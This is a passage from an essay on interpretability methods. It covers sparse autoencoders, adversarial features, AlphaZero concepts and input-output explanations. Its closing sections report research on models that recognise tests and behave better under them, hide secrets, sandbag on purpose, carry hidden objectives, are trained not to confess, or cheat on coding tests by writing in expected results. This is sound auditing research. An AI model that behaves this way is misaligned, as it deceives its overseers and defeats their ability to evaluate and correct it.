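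The share of items that are real or correctly labelled is harder to establish. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a statistical filter for false discoveries to 512 very active items from Pythia-70M and found that 129 helped to predict whether a film review was positive. The paper describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation, but an item for dates could be real and have nothing to do with sentiment.

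Kim and colleagues had three experts assess a dictionary of 16,384 items and estimated that 45 to 51% had good explanations. But each expert settled only 85 to 106 items by hand, and a simple classifier extended their judgments to the rest. On a set of difficult cases, the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect, while the experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. The experts did agree that most failures came from items with no coherent pattern, which better descriptions wouldn't fix.

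*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) applies Freiesleben's two tests, coactivation and functional role, to dictionary items. Using public SAEs for Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results Anthropic had reported for its own model. But the effect of changing an item depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context, and items with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

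### Useful without being unique

Many people who work with SAEs accept most of this and still defend using them. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

This reply works well for some claims. Suppressing the "Texas" items either changes the model's answer or doesn't, and the result stands even if another dictionary would have split "Texas" into five items instead of two.

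A dictionary of learned features can't support claims about everything in a network unless it is complete. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to establish, for instance, that the model will never lie. But if a dictionary has no item for deception, the network may have no such feature, the dictionary may have missed it, or several other items may have absorbed it. Counts are unreliable for the same reason, since the same network is counted as having six features or nine depending on who trained the dictionary.

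Unlike methods that start from a list of concepts, SAEs can also turn up things nobody was looking for. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme when it reached the end of that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating one for "green" changed how the line ended, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

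A search for the concept "rabbit" might have found the same features, but they were active in a surprising place. The example is also an easy one, since a planned word is about the easiest kind of feature to recognise. Somebody still has to work out what each feature stands for, as with the high-low frequency detectors, so the assumption about access remains. The monosemanticity assumption, that each feature has a single meaning, remains too.

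### Building legible parts

Engineers can train a network that is more likely to have readable parts, instead of searching for them in a finished one. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a network has few connections, which makes it difficult to spread a feature over many neurons and leaves far fewer paths to trace.

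The researchers wrote simple tasks and searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do each one with everything else fixed at its average value. Among models that predicted text equally well, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers. One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer prepares for this mainly with two neurons, one that detects a quotation mark and one that distinguishes single marks from double ones. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

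Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from their account of its parts that a long enough text would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The model did fail this way on longer inputs, although the original task hadn't revealed the problem.

Setting more weights to zero makes a model of a given size easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. By itself, the method explains only the specially trained sparse model, not the ordinary models people use, but they had some early success in linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary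 one to help explain it.

### What a circuit needs from its parts

Sparse weights make the assumption about location more nearly true, while SAEs try to avoid it. In both cases, the explanation depends on whether the parts have stable roles, so that a researcher can use what a part did on some inputs to predict what it will do on others. The items for "the" and "whose" make features harder to count, but they could be treated as a single part of a circuit because they have similar effects. An item whose effect changes unpredictably with the context is a much bigger problem, even if its label fits the texts that activate it.

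A stable role doesn't require an everyday meaning. Suppose a small network has to report whether exactly one of two lamps is on. It receives a and b, each 1 for on and 0 for off, and computes

ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

The result is 0 if both lamps are off, 1 − 0 = 1 if one is on, and 2 − 2 = 0 if both are on. Neither unit detects "exactly one lamp". The left-hand unit responds most strongly when both lamps are on, where the correct output is 0, so a label based on its strongest activation would be misleading. Its output makes sense only together with the other unit, which cancels it in that case. A person can understand this circuit completely, and predict the effect of removing either unit, without having a separate concept for each one.

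## Whether networks use features that people lack

As the two-lamp circuit suggests, the claim that people can understand a network's features can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another. A feature is familiar if people already have the concept. For Freiesleben, one person who uses the concept and can communicate about it is enough. A feature is learnable if people could acquire the concept. It is describable if someone can put it into words well enough to predict what the network will do.

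People may be able to learn a feature that they don't yet know or can't describe. For example, people could have learned about high-low frequency detectors long before these were familiar. Most people can learn to ride a bicycle but can't describe how they balance. The assumption about access requires only that people could learn or describe the features, not that they already know them.

### Features too faint to see

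The best evidence that networks use unfamiliar features comes from adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the noise changes features that help to predict what a photograph shows. Many researchers had previously treated these errors as flaws in the network.

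"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as any function that turns an input x into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the class on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can cancel or reverse its correlation with the class.

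For example, imagine a chessboard pattern laid over grey photographs of 1,024 pixels each, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Suppose that in pictures of cats the pixels under white squares are on average 0.01 brighter than those under black squares, and in pictures of dogs they are 0.01 darker. If each pixel also varies at random by about 0.1, nobody could see the pattern. But a network can average the 512 pixels under each colour of square, which cuts the random variation in the difference between the two averages to about 0.006. The sign of the difference then tells cats from dogs correctly about 95% of the time. An adversary can reverse the sign in a picture of a cat by making the pixels under white squares 0.01 darker and those under black squares 0.01 brighter.

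Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "incomprehensible to humans", but people can understand a feature without being able to see it. The chessboard feature, for example, is invisible but can be described exactly in a few words.

To find out whether real networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features predicted the label. For each photograph in CIFAR-10, they picked a class at random and altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class. They then changed the label to match, so a picture that still looks like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

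A network that could learn only from features people can see would have gained nothing from this training. The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by guessing.

The small changes might have added a faint trace of visible features, such as a hint of cat's ears, and a follow-up study found that such traces could explain a little of the accuracy. To address this possibility, the researchers also ran a version in which they changed the labels by a fixed rule, for example labeling every dog a cat. Visible features then predict the training labels well, but a network that relied on them would call real dogs cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

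This is strong evidence that image networks can learn features that people don't notice, and that these features still work on new photographs. It doesn't show how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on them. Some adversarial examples don't involve such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit a weakness specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these exist, and cite an earlier demonstration that a network trained on them learns nothing useful for ordinary images.

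The result also exposes a weakness in synthesised images. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods which build human preferences into an explanation can hide features that matter to the network, citing work by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert as an example. A method that favours natural-looking images would smooth away a faint chessboard pattern even if the unit responded strongly to it. The resulting picture may show only features that raise the unit's activation, but it leaves some of those features out.

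### Concepts, proxies or artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) accepts that these features carry information that is reliably present in the world. This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. He connects the features to the philosophical question of natural kinds, which are categories that exist regardless of people's purposes. If a network predicts well with a category that nobody has thought of, it may have found such a kind. But Buckner also calls for a theory of artefacts. Suppose most pictures of one animal came from the same make of camera, which left a faint pattern on each. The pattern would predict the animal in every photograph from that source, even though it came from the camera.

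People may perceive some of what the networks pick up. Buckner discusses a study in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did better than chance for most of the images. They could have done so by noticing a vague resemblance, without understanding what the networks had picked up.

According to Freiesleben's summary, Boge thinks that networks don't learn concepts. Instead, they develop "functional concept proxies", which function like a concept in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. A proxy for "dog" might separate dogs from cats in ordinary photographs but have no connection with animals, barking or leads. If Boge is right, even a familiar label can mislead people into expecting the network to behave sensibly in contexts where the proxy no longer works. He also thinks that networks can develop proxies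 for scientific concepts that people haven't learned and may never have access to.

Freiesleben guesses that people use only a small share of the concepts that are useful for prediction alone. He adds that a network can have familiar features but weigh them differently than people do. A person would recognize a panda by its shape even if its fur had a gibbon-like texture, but a network may give the texture more weight.

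### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

If networks have concepts that people lack, people might be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach some to chess grandmasters. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays better than any person. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search uses the network to compare many possible continuations.

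The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with others that it rejected. They looked for a direction v in one layer along which the chosen continuation gives the higher reading at each step:

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the layer's activity in the chosen continuation and z⁻ its activity in a rejected one. They preferred directions with few nonzero weights. Nobody had to supply a concept or examples of one, because the search had already sorted the continuations into better and worse.

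Many of these directions represented well-known ideas or applied to only one position. To filter them, the researchers collected other positions that fitted each direction. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the directions. For those that remained, training on these positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

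To select concepts that were new to people, the researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a direction only if activity from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than activity from the grandmasters' games could, which removed another 27.1%. This test measures what people play, and players may understand ideas that rarely appear in their games.

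Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
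| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the players may have learned only to look for strange moves, though players at this level already do that. Comparing them with grandmasters who had studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would help distinguish this from learning the concepts. The filters kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

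The players learned the concepts without being given names or descriptions for them, and the researchers say it is difficult to label the concepts without oversimplifying them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated to the same square. That weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen. Players know each of these ideas, but the combination was new. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers say it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

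If the grandmasters' improvement is real, people can at least partly learn these concepts, even though nobody can yet describe them well. So people may be able to learn a concept even when a description of it fails to predict AlphaZero's next move. But a grandmaster who finds the right move in half the puzzles may have learned something slightly different from what AlphaZero uses.

### Do different learners arrive at the same features?

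Some researchers expect networks to use features that people lack only rarely, because some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of learner, including people, will arrive at much the same high-level concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent things more and more alike as they improve, even when one learns from pictures and another from text, because they all model the same world.

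AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that networks learn features people also use. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activity. AlphaZero never saw a human game, whereas a language model might pick up human concepts from its training text. Another method, which didn't start from a list of concepts, also found several patterns in AlphaZero's activity that people could interpret. These results don't prove that the network uses the concepts, but it would be odd for so many to appear by accident.

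Networks also converge on features that people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues used one network, a ResNet-50, to make adversarial changes to photographs, then relabelled the photographs and trained five other designs on them. The designs that learned the most were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. The natural explanation is that these designs tend to learn the same non-robust features as ResNet-50. So even close agreement between networks doesn't establish that people share the features.

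The usual measure of agreement between networks is also weaker than a test of whether they share the same features. Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking whether they place the same items close together. Rotating all the activity in a layer leaves every distance unchanged, so two networks could agree perfectly on this measure even if no unit in one matched a unit in the other.

AlphaZero suggests that the features networks learn overlap only partly with human concepts. It rediscovered much of what chess players know and apparently also learned things they don't.

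### Parts that mean something only in context

A feature that people can't interpret may still represent an ordinary concept. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this point in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), an essay that separates several claims researchers often conflate. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. The monosemanticity assumption is that people can interpret each of these directions on its own.

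Smith thinks the evidence supports the weak hypothesis and that the strong one is probably false. The monosemanticity assumption is separate, since a network could represent everything as directions and still have many directions that people can't interpret individually. The strong hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption together imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model, but neither implies it alone.

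His example of a feature that breaks the monosemanticity assumption is a loop counter. Suppose a network repeats some step, and one direction records how many times it has done so. A value of 2 means two rounds are finished, whether the network is adding digits or checking rhymes. The texts that most activate this direction would have no subject in common, so a researcher who looked only at them would probably call the direction polysemantic, though someone who knew the procedure would understand it at once.

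People can describe the counter, but only together with the procedure it belongs to. A unit that gets a poor score from its top examples may therefore be a counter of this kind, so the score alone is not evidence that the unit represents a concept people lack.

Smith found a milder case in the small Pythia models. In a circuit for relative clauses, several sparse autoencoder latents seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most activated them across the dataset suggested something more specific. A label based on those texts would have missed their role in the circuit.

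### Knowledge without a feature

Smith also doubts that a network needs a feature for every piece of knowledge it uses. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued against the idea that a system can act on knowledge only if some part of it represents that knowledge. Dennett called the alternative tacit representation. A chess player might look up an explicit rule for how knights move, or might have a collection of habits that together produce only legal knight moves, even though no single habit contains the rule.

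Suppose AlphaZero chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep found that the chosen move leads to better positions. Parts of the network may represent how good a position is, but the reason for the choice may exist only at the level of the whole system.

This is more of a problem for the assumption about existence than for the one about access. People understand how a search works and could explain the choice by showing which positions it reached, but they would not find a feature that contained the reason. The directions that Schut and colleagues found suggest that some of what distinguishes the moves the search chooses has a counterpart in the network. However, a direction that separates good continuations from bad ones is not necessarily what made the search choose between them.

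In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. His main objection is a regress. If a model understands Arabic by activating an Arabic feature, one still has to explain how that feature recognises Arabic. It might respond only to the alphabet or also to grammar, and its label would be the same either way. Tracing the feature back through simpler ones to individual tokens can stop the regress, but the explanation then lies in how the simpler features combine, which a catalogue of features leaves out.

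A model could pursue a goal that none of its features represents. Many animals, for example, behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing in them represents that goal. Even a complete list of the model's features would omit such a goal, so checking each feature might not be enough to make the model safe.

This shows that trained networks could have tacit knowledge, but how common it is remains an empirical question. One reader commented that current techniques can't distinguish a network that doesn't fit the strong hypothesis from one that fits it but has features nobody can interpret. Smith replied that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it clearly contributes to a network's computation but nobody can usefully express it as separate directions. He pointed to existing evidence that some features need more than one dimension. But such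 features can be familiar to people, so this evidence again concerns the form of a representation, not whether people can understand it.

### Searching with examples

The features researchers find also depend on their methods. Concept activation vectors, the directions that TCAV computes from example images, can only reveal familiar concepts. Researchers used them to discover that one network relied on red to recognise fire engines and that another associated aprons with women.

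Such a direction also captures whatever distinguishes the examples, which may not be the concept the researcher had in mind. Freiesleben imagines a set of images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The direction for "basketball" might then be a direction for "orange".

Schut and colleagues took their examples from AlphaZero's search instead of from people. This works in chess because AlphaZero itself ranks the possible continuations. An ordinary image classifier or chatbot has no built-in search that could sort its activity this way.

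### Putting activations into words

Language models can also be used to look for features without naming them in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe in ordinary text the original's activity at a single token. A second, shortened copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried the information.

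For an activation h, a reconstruction ĥ and the average activation h̄, they measure

variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. The researchers first trained the copies on another Claude model's summaries of texts, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the describer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, and the score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the Claude models they studied.

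Some of the 20 to 40% shortfall in the score comes from the method, so it doesn't measure how much of what the model represents is left out by words. Each description is under 500 tokens long, the reconstructor makes mistakes, and the score was still rising slowly with more training. A longer description or a better reconstructor might recover much of what is missing.

The score can also make a description look more complete than it is, because it measures how much of the variance the description captures, not how much that variance matters to the model's output. Suppose a layer's activity has two independent parts, with variances of 99 and 1, and the smaller part determines whether the model answers yes or no. A description that captured the larger part perfectly and missed the smaller one would score 0.99 but contain no information about the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found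 a hint of this mismatch across models. Their system for Claude Opus 4.6 had lower reconstruction scores than those for two smaller models, yet did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information that the activity should hold.

A good reconstruction doesn't require a readable description. When the researchers skipped the initial training on summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction score went up, apparently because the two copies had developed a private code. This didn't seem to happen with the initial training. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the reader was a copy of the model, so it could fill in details that a person wouldn't infer from the same text.

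The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Still, the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

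A better test of whether a feature can be described is to change the description and predict what the model will do. Using the rhyming couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had studied, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house" in the description, along with related words. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity and added the difference to the model. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

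In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention a preferred answer, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

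These descriptions can reveal things that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. But "native Russian speaker" is a familiar concept, as is every other concept in the published examples.

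It isn't clear what the method would do with a feature that people have no words for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. Researchers could test this by training a model to use an artificial category that has no name and is unfamiliar to people. They could then check whether people who read the method's descriptions learn to apply the category to new cases.

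## Treating the model as an input-output function

Freiesleben and colleagues consider it hopeless to learn about the world from a network's single elements. They propose treating the whole network as a function and studying how its outputs depend on its inputs. The resulting explanation doesn't refer to units, directions or dictionary items, so it doesn't matter whether any of these has a meaning.

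This approach rests on holistic representationality, the idea that only the model as a whole represents the phenomenon. In the linear model of school grades, the finding was a single number, 0.77, but with a neural network the researcher has to calculate the finding from the predictions. Researchers call methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs model-agnostic, because they work equally well on a neural network, a decision tree or a formula.

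### From a question to an answer

Each way of measuring error has a best possible model, which statisticians call the optimal predictor. For squared error, it gives the average outcome for each combination of inputs, and for the share of wrong answers, it gives the most probable class. A well-trained network comes close to the optimal predictor, however its parts achieve this. So if we could use the optimal predictor to answer a question about students, we can use the network to answer it approximately.

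A property descriptor is a calculation that takes a whole model and returns the answer to one such question. Freiesleben and colleagues build one in five steps for the neural network that predicts the Portuguese students' maths grades from all the available data about them.

The researcher first formalises the question. "How do language skills relate to maths skills?" becomes "What is the average maths grade Y of students with a given Portuguese grade Xₚ?", or

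Q = E[Y | Xₚ]

She then checks that the question is identifiable, meaning that the optimal predictor m, together with some knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, would be enough to answer it. The optimal predictor gives the average maths grade of students who share every recorded attribute X, which is more specific than she wants. But she can average its predictions over all the students with the same Portuguese grade:

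E[Y | Xₚ] = E[m(X) | Xₚ]

To do this, she has to know how common each combination of the other attributes is among students with that Portuguese grade.

The third step is to design the descriptor, which applies the same calculation to the actual network m̂:

g(m̂)(xₚ) = E[m̂(X) | Xₚ = xₚ]

A graph of this quantity for every grade xₚ is a conditional partial dependence plot. The descriptor must also be continuous, so that a network close to the optimal predictor gives an answer close to the right one.

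Fourth, she estimates the answer from the students she has. If three students had a Portuguese grade of 12 and the network predicted maths grades of 9, 10 and 14 for them, her estimate for a grade of 12 would be the average, 11. To get more cases at each grade, Freiesleben and colleagues add six copies of the data in which every Portuguese grade is one, two or three points higher or lower. They justify this by noting that students have good and bad days and that teachers grade inconsistently.

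The last step is to quantify the uncertainty, which arises because the network differs from the optimal predictor and because the data contain only a limited number of students. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from the network. Calculating a confidence interval that covers both sources requires assuming that the training procedure would find the optimal predictor on average, and nobody can test that assumption.

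In the resulting plot, the maths grade rises clearly with the Portuguese grade between about 8 and 17 and much less outside that range. The linear model can't show this change in slope, because its slope is 0.77 everywhere. But few students have Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17, and the confidence intervals there are wide. The researcher can trust the relationship in the middle of the range, but she needs more data before she concludes anything about the ends.

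She hardly needs a network for this question, since she could average the recorded maths grades directly. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend their approach mainly when the inputs are easy to collect and the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future, so that the model can fill the gaps. They advise against it when other methods can calculate the answer more reliably.

The answer also describes only an association. The plot doesn't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's maths, because both grades might depend on something else, such as help at home. To find out, a researcher would need an experiment or further assumptions about what causes what.

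### Auditors and scientists

Freiesleben and colleagues think that much confusion about explanation methods comes from mixing up two goals, learning from a model and auditing it. A scientist who uses a model to learn about students trusts it as a source of knowledge, while an auditor distrusts it and checks it against known facts, laws or ethical norms. A scientist should audit and improve a model before relying on it, but the two goals can require different methods even on the same model.

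The difference is greatest when inputs depend on one another. Suppose a school stores each Portuguese grade twice, as a and b, so the two always match. One model predicts that the maths grade will equal a, another b, and a third 3a − 2b. The models agree on every real record, but if a researcher raises a by one point and leaves b alone, their predictions rise by 1, 0 and 3 points. Many popular methods change one input at a time like this, so they test the model on records that could never occur. The conditional method averages over realistic records, where b always rises with a, and gives an increase of 1 for every model.

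For a scientist, 1 is the right answer, because students who score one point higher in Portuguese are also predicted to score one point higher in maths. But an auditor would want to know that one model ignores *a*, and that another would make a badly wrong prediction if somebody mistyped a single copy. The conditional method hides both facts. It could also suggest that a bank's model uses an applicant's ethnicity when the model uses a postcode that correlates with it.

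Auditors therefore have good reason to test unrealistic inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this, as well as an auditor's interest in single elements. A method designed to give the same result for every equally accurate network can't show how a particular network recognises dogs.

### Inputs that already mean something

The grades example works partly because a Portuguese grade means something before anyone builds a model. A photograph reaches a network as pixels, and although the average prediction for photographs in which pixel 4,017 has a certain brightness is easy to define, nobody would need to know it. In the faint chessboard pattern that separated cats from dogs, a single pixel would identify the animal correctly only about 52% of the time, compared with about 95% for the whole pattern. Someone who studied the pixels one by one would therefore miss the feature, and they could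 look for the whole pattern only if they already knew about it.

Freiesleben and colleagues list this as an open problem. Using their method on images requires a way to translate concepts such as objects into pixels, and they say such translations are notoriously hard to find. They suggest deep learning may help, but then the explanation would depend on a second network having learned a concept that people recognise, which is the assumption about access again. A version of the assumption about location also returns, because the method works best when each concept has its own input. Language models are an intermediate case because people understand most of the words in a prompt, but a concept such as sarcasm seldom depends on a single word.

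### A defence of approximate explanations

Model-agnostic methods are one kind of "post-hoc" method, which explains a finished model instead of making the model readable from the start. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Bilodeau and others prove that widely used methods for scoring the importance of inputs can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

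Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that science has always relied on simplifications. An approximate explanation can provide knowledge if researchers state where it holds and test what it predicts. Oh also points out that even a model people can read from the start only approximates the world. As for the proofs, Bilodeau and others found that methods designed for a specific question can be much more reliable than general-purpose ones.

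The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and others, who trained networks on images of human pancreas tissue. The best network relied more on two less-studied kinds of hormone cell and on nerve tissue than on the insulin-producing cells that most accounts of the disease emphasise. The researchers used methods that highlight the important parts of an image, then turned what they saw into measurable quantities, such as the distance from clusters of hormone cells to the nearest fat cells. They found this distance was shorter in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

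This is a good answer to the problem with pixels, though it depends on experts who could recognise what the network had highlighted. It is also a better defence of scientific inference than of auditing. The finding about fat cells rests on measurements of tissue, so it would stand even if the highlighted regions misrepresented how the network worked. An auditor has no such second source of evidence, because the network itself is under study. Oh limits the argument to models that help scientists make discoveries and excludes generative models, such as chatbots.

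### Models that behave alike

Behavioural tests can't distinguish two models that agree on every input tested. A model that takes 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion possible combinations. If it behaves badly on exactly one of them, a million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Advanced language models make this harder because they can often recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's pre-release tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity corresponding to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction may have had other effects, so the model wouldn't necessarily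 misbehave 8% of the time in ordinary use, but the rise shows that the 0% was misleading. Anthropic describes the general danger as deploying systems that are "right for the wrong reasons".

Changing a model's internal activity has exposed other problems that ordinary tests missed. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) found substantial bias in predictions where a standard input-output test seemed to show little. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model that had learned to keep the user's gender secret answered that it had no information about the user's gender, while its internal activity strongly signalled "female". The researchers say they picked this example for its clarity.

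One reply is that these hidden differences do affect behaviour on some inputs, so a better search would find them. The bias study supports this, because its researchers confirmed their result by changing the inputs in a different way. If two models agreed on every possible input, their users would never notice a difference. A hidden difference could still matter if somebody trained the models further, because the same new examples might change them in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi oppose the holistic view, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. On their view, two models that behave identically can still need different explanations.

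### Behavioural and internal audits on the same task

Since 2025, researchers have compared the two approaches by hiding an objective or behavior in a model and testing who can find it. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. But the successful teams relied on training documents that revealed the objective, so their success wasn't due to the internals alone. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions. Another team was allowed to use prompts, internals or further training to detect this, but couldn't do so reliably.

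A larger comparison favoured behavioural methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as investigator, could chat with each model and sometimes use an additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the runs. The best tools, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

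Tools that used the models' internals helped mainly with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse. In one case, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) increased the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the prompt-writing tools reached 15 in 16.

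The investigator was part of the problem. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The SAE items pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same evidence.

A tool for interpreting a model may seem useful only because nobody asked the model to explain itself, which may be enough if it answers honestly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned a false explanation that named other fields, and some learned no explanation. A language model then guessed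 each rule from ten decisions, in some cases with additional information. The table gives the percentage of new decisions that the guessed rule predicted correctly.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP score for each field | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
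| SAE items | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP, which Arora and colleagues had used to choose neurons, was the most useful internal method. Here it scored the input fields instead, so nobody had to interpret a unit. Freiesleben and colleagues count methods based on a network's sensitivity to its inputs as part of the holistic approach, because these methods treat the network as one function whose slope can be measured. As in the grades example, RelP had the advantage that every field already had a name. Its lead was also modest. A simple program given only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree scored between 76.3% and 78.5%.

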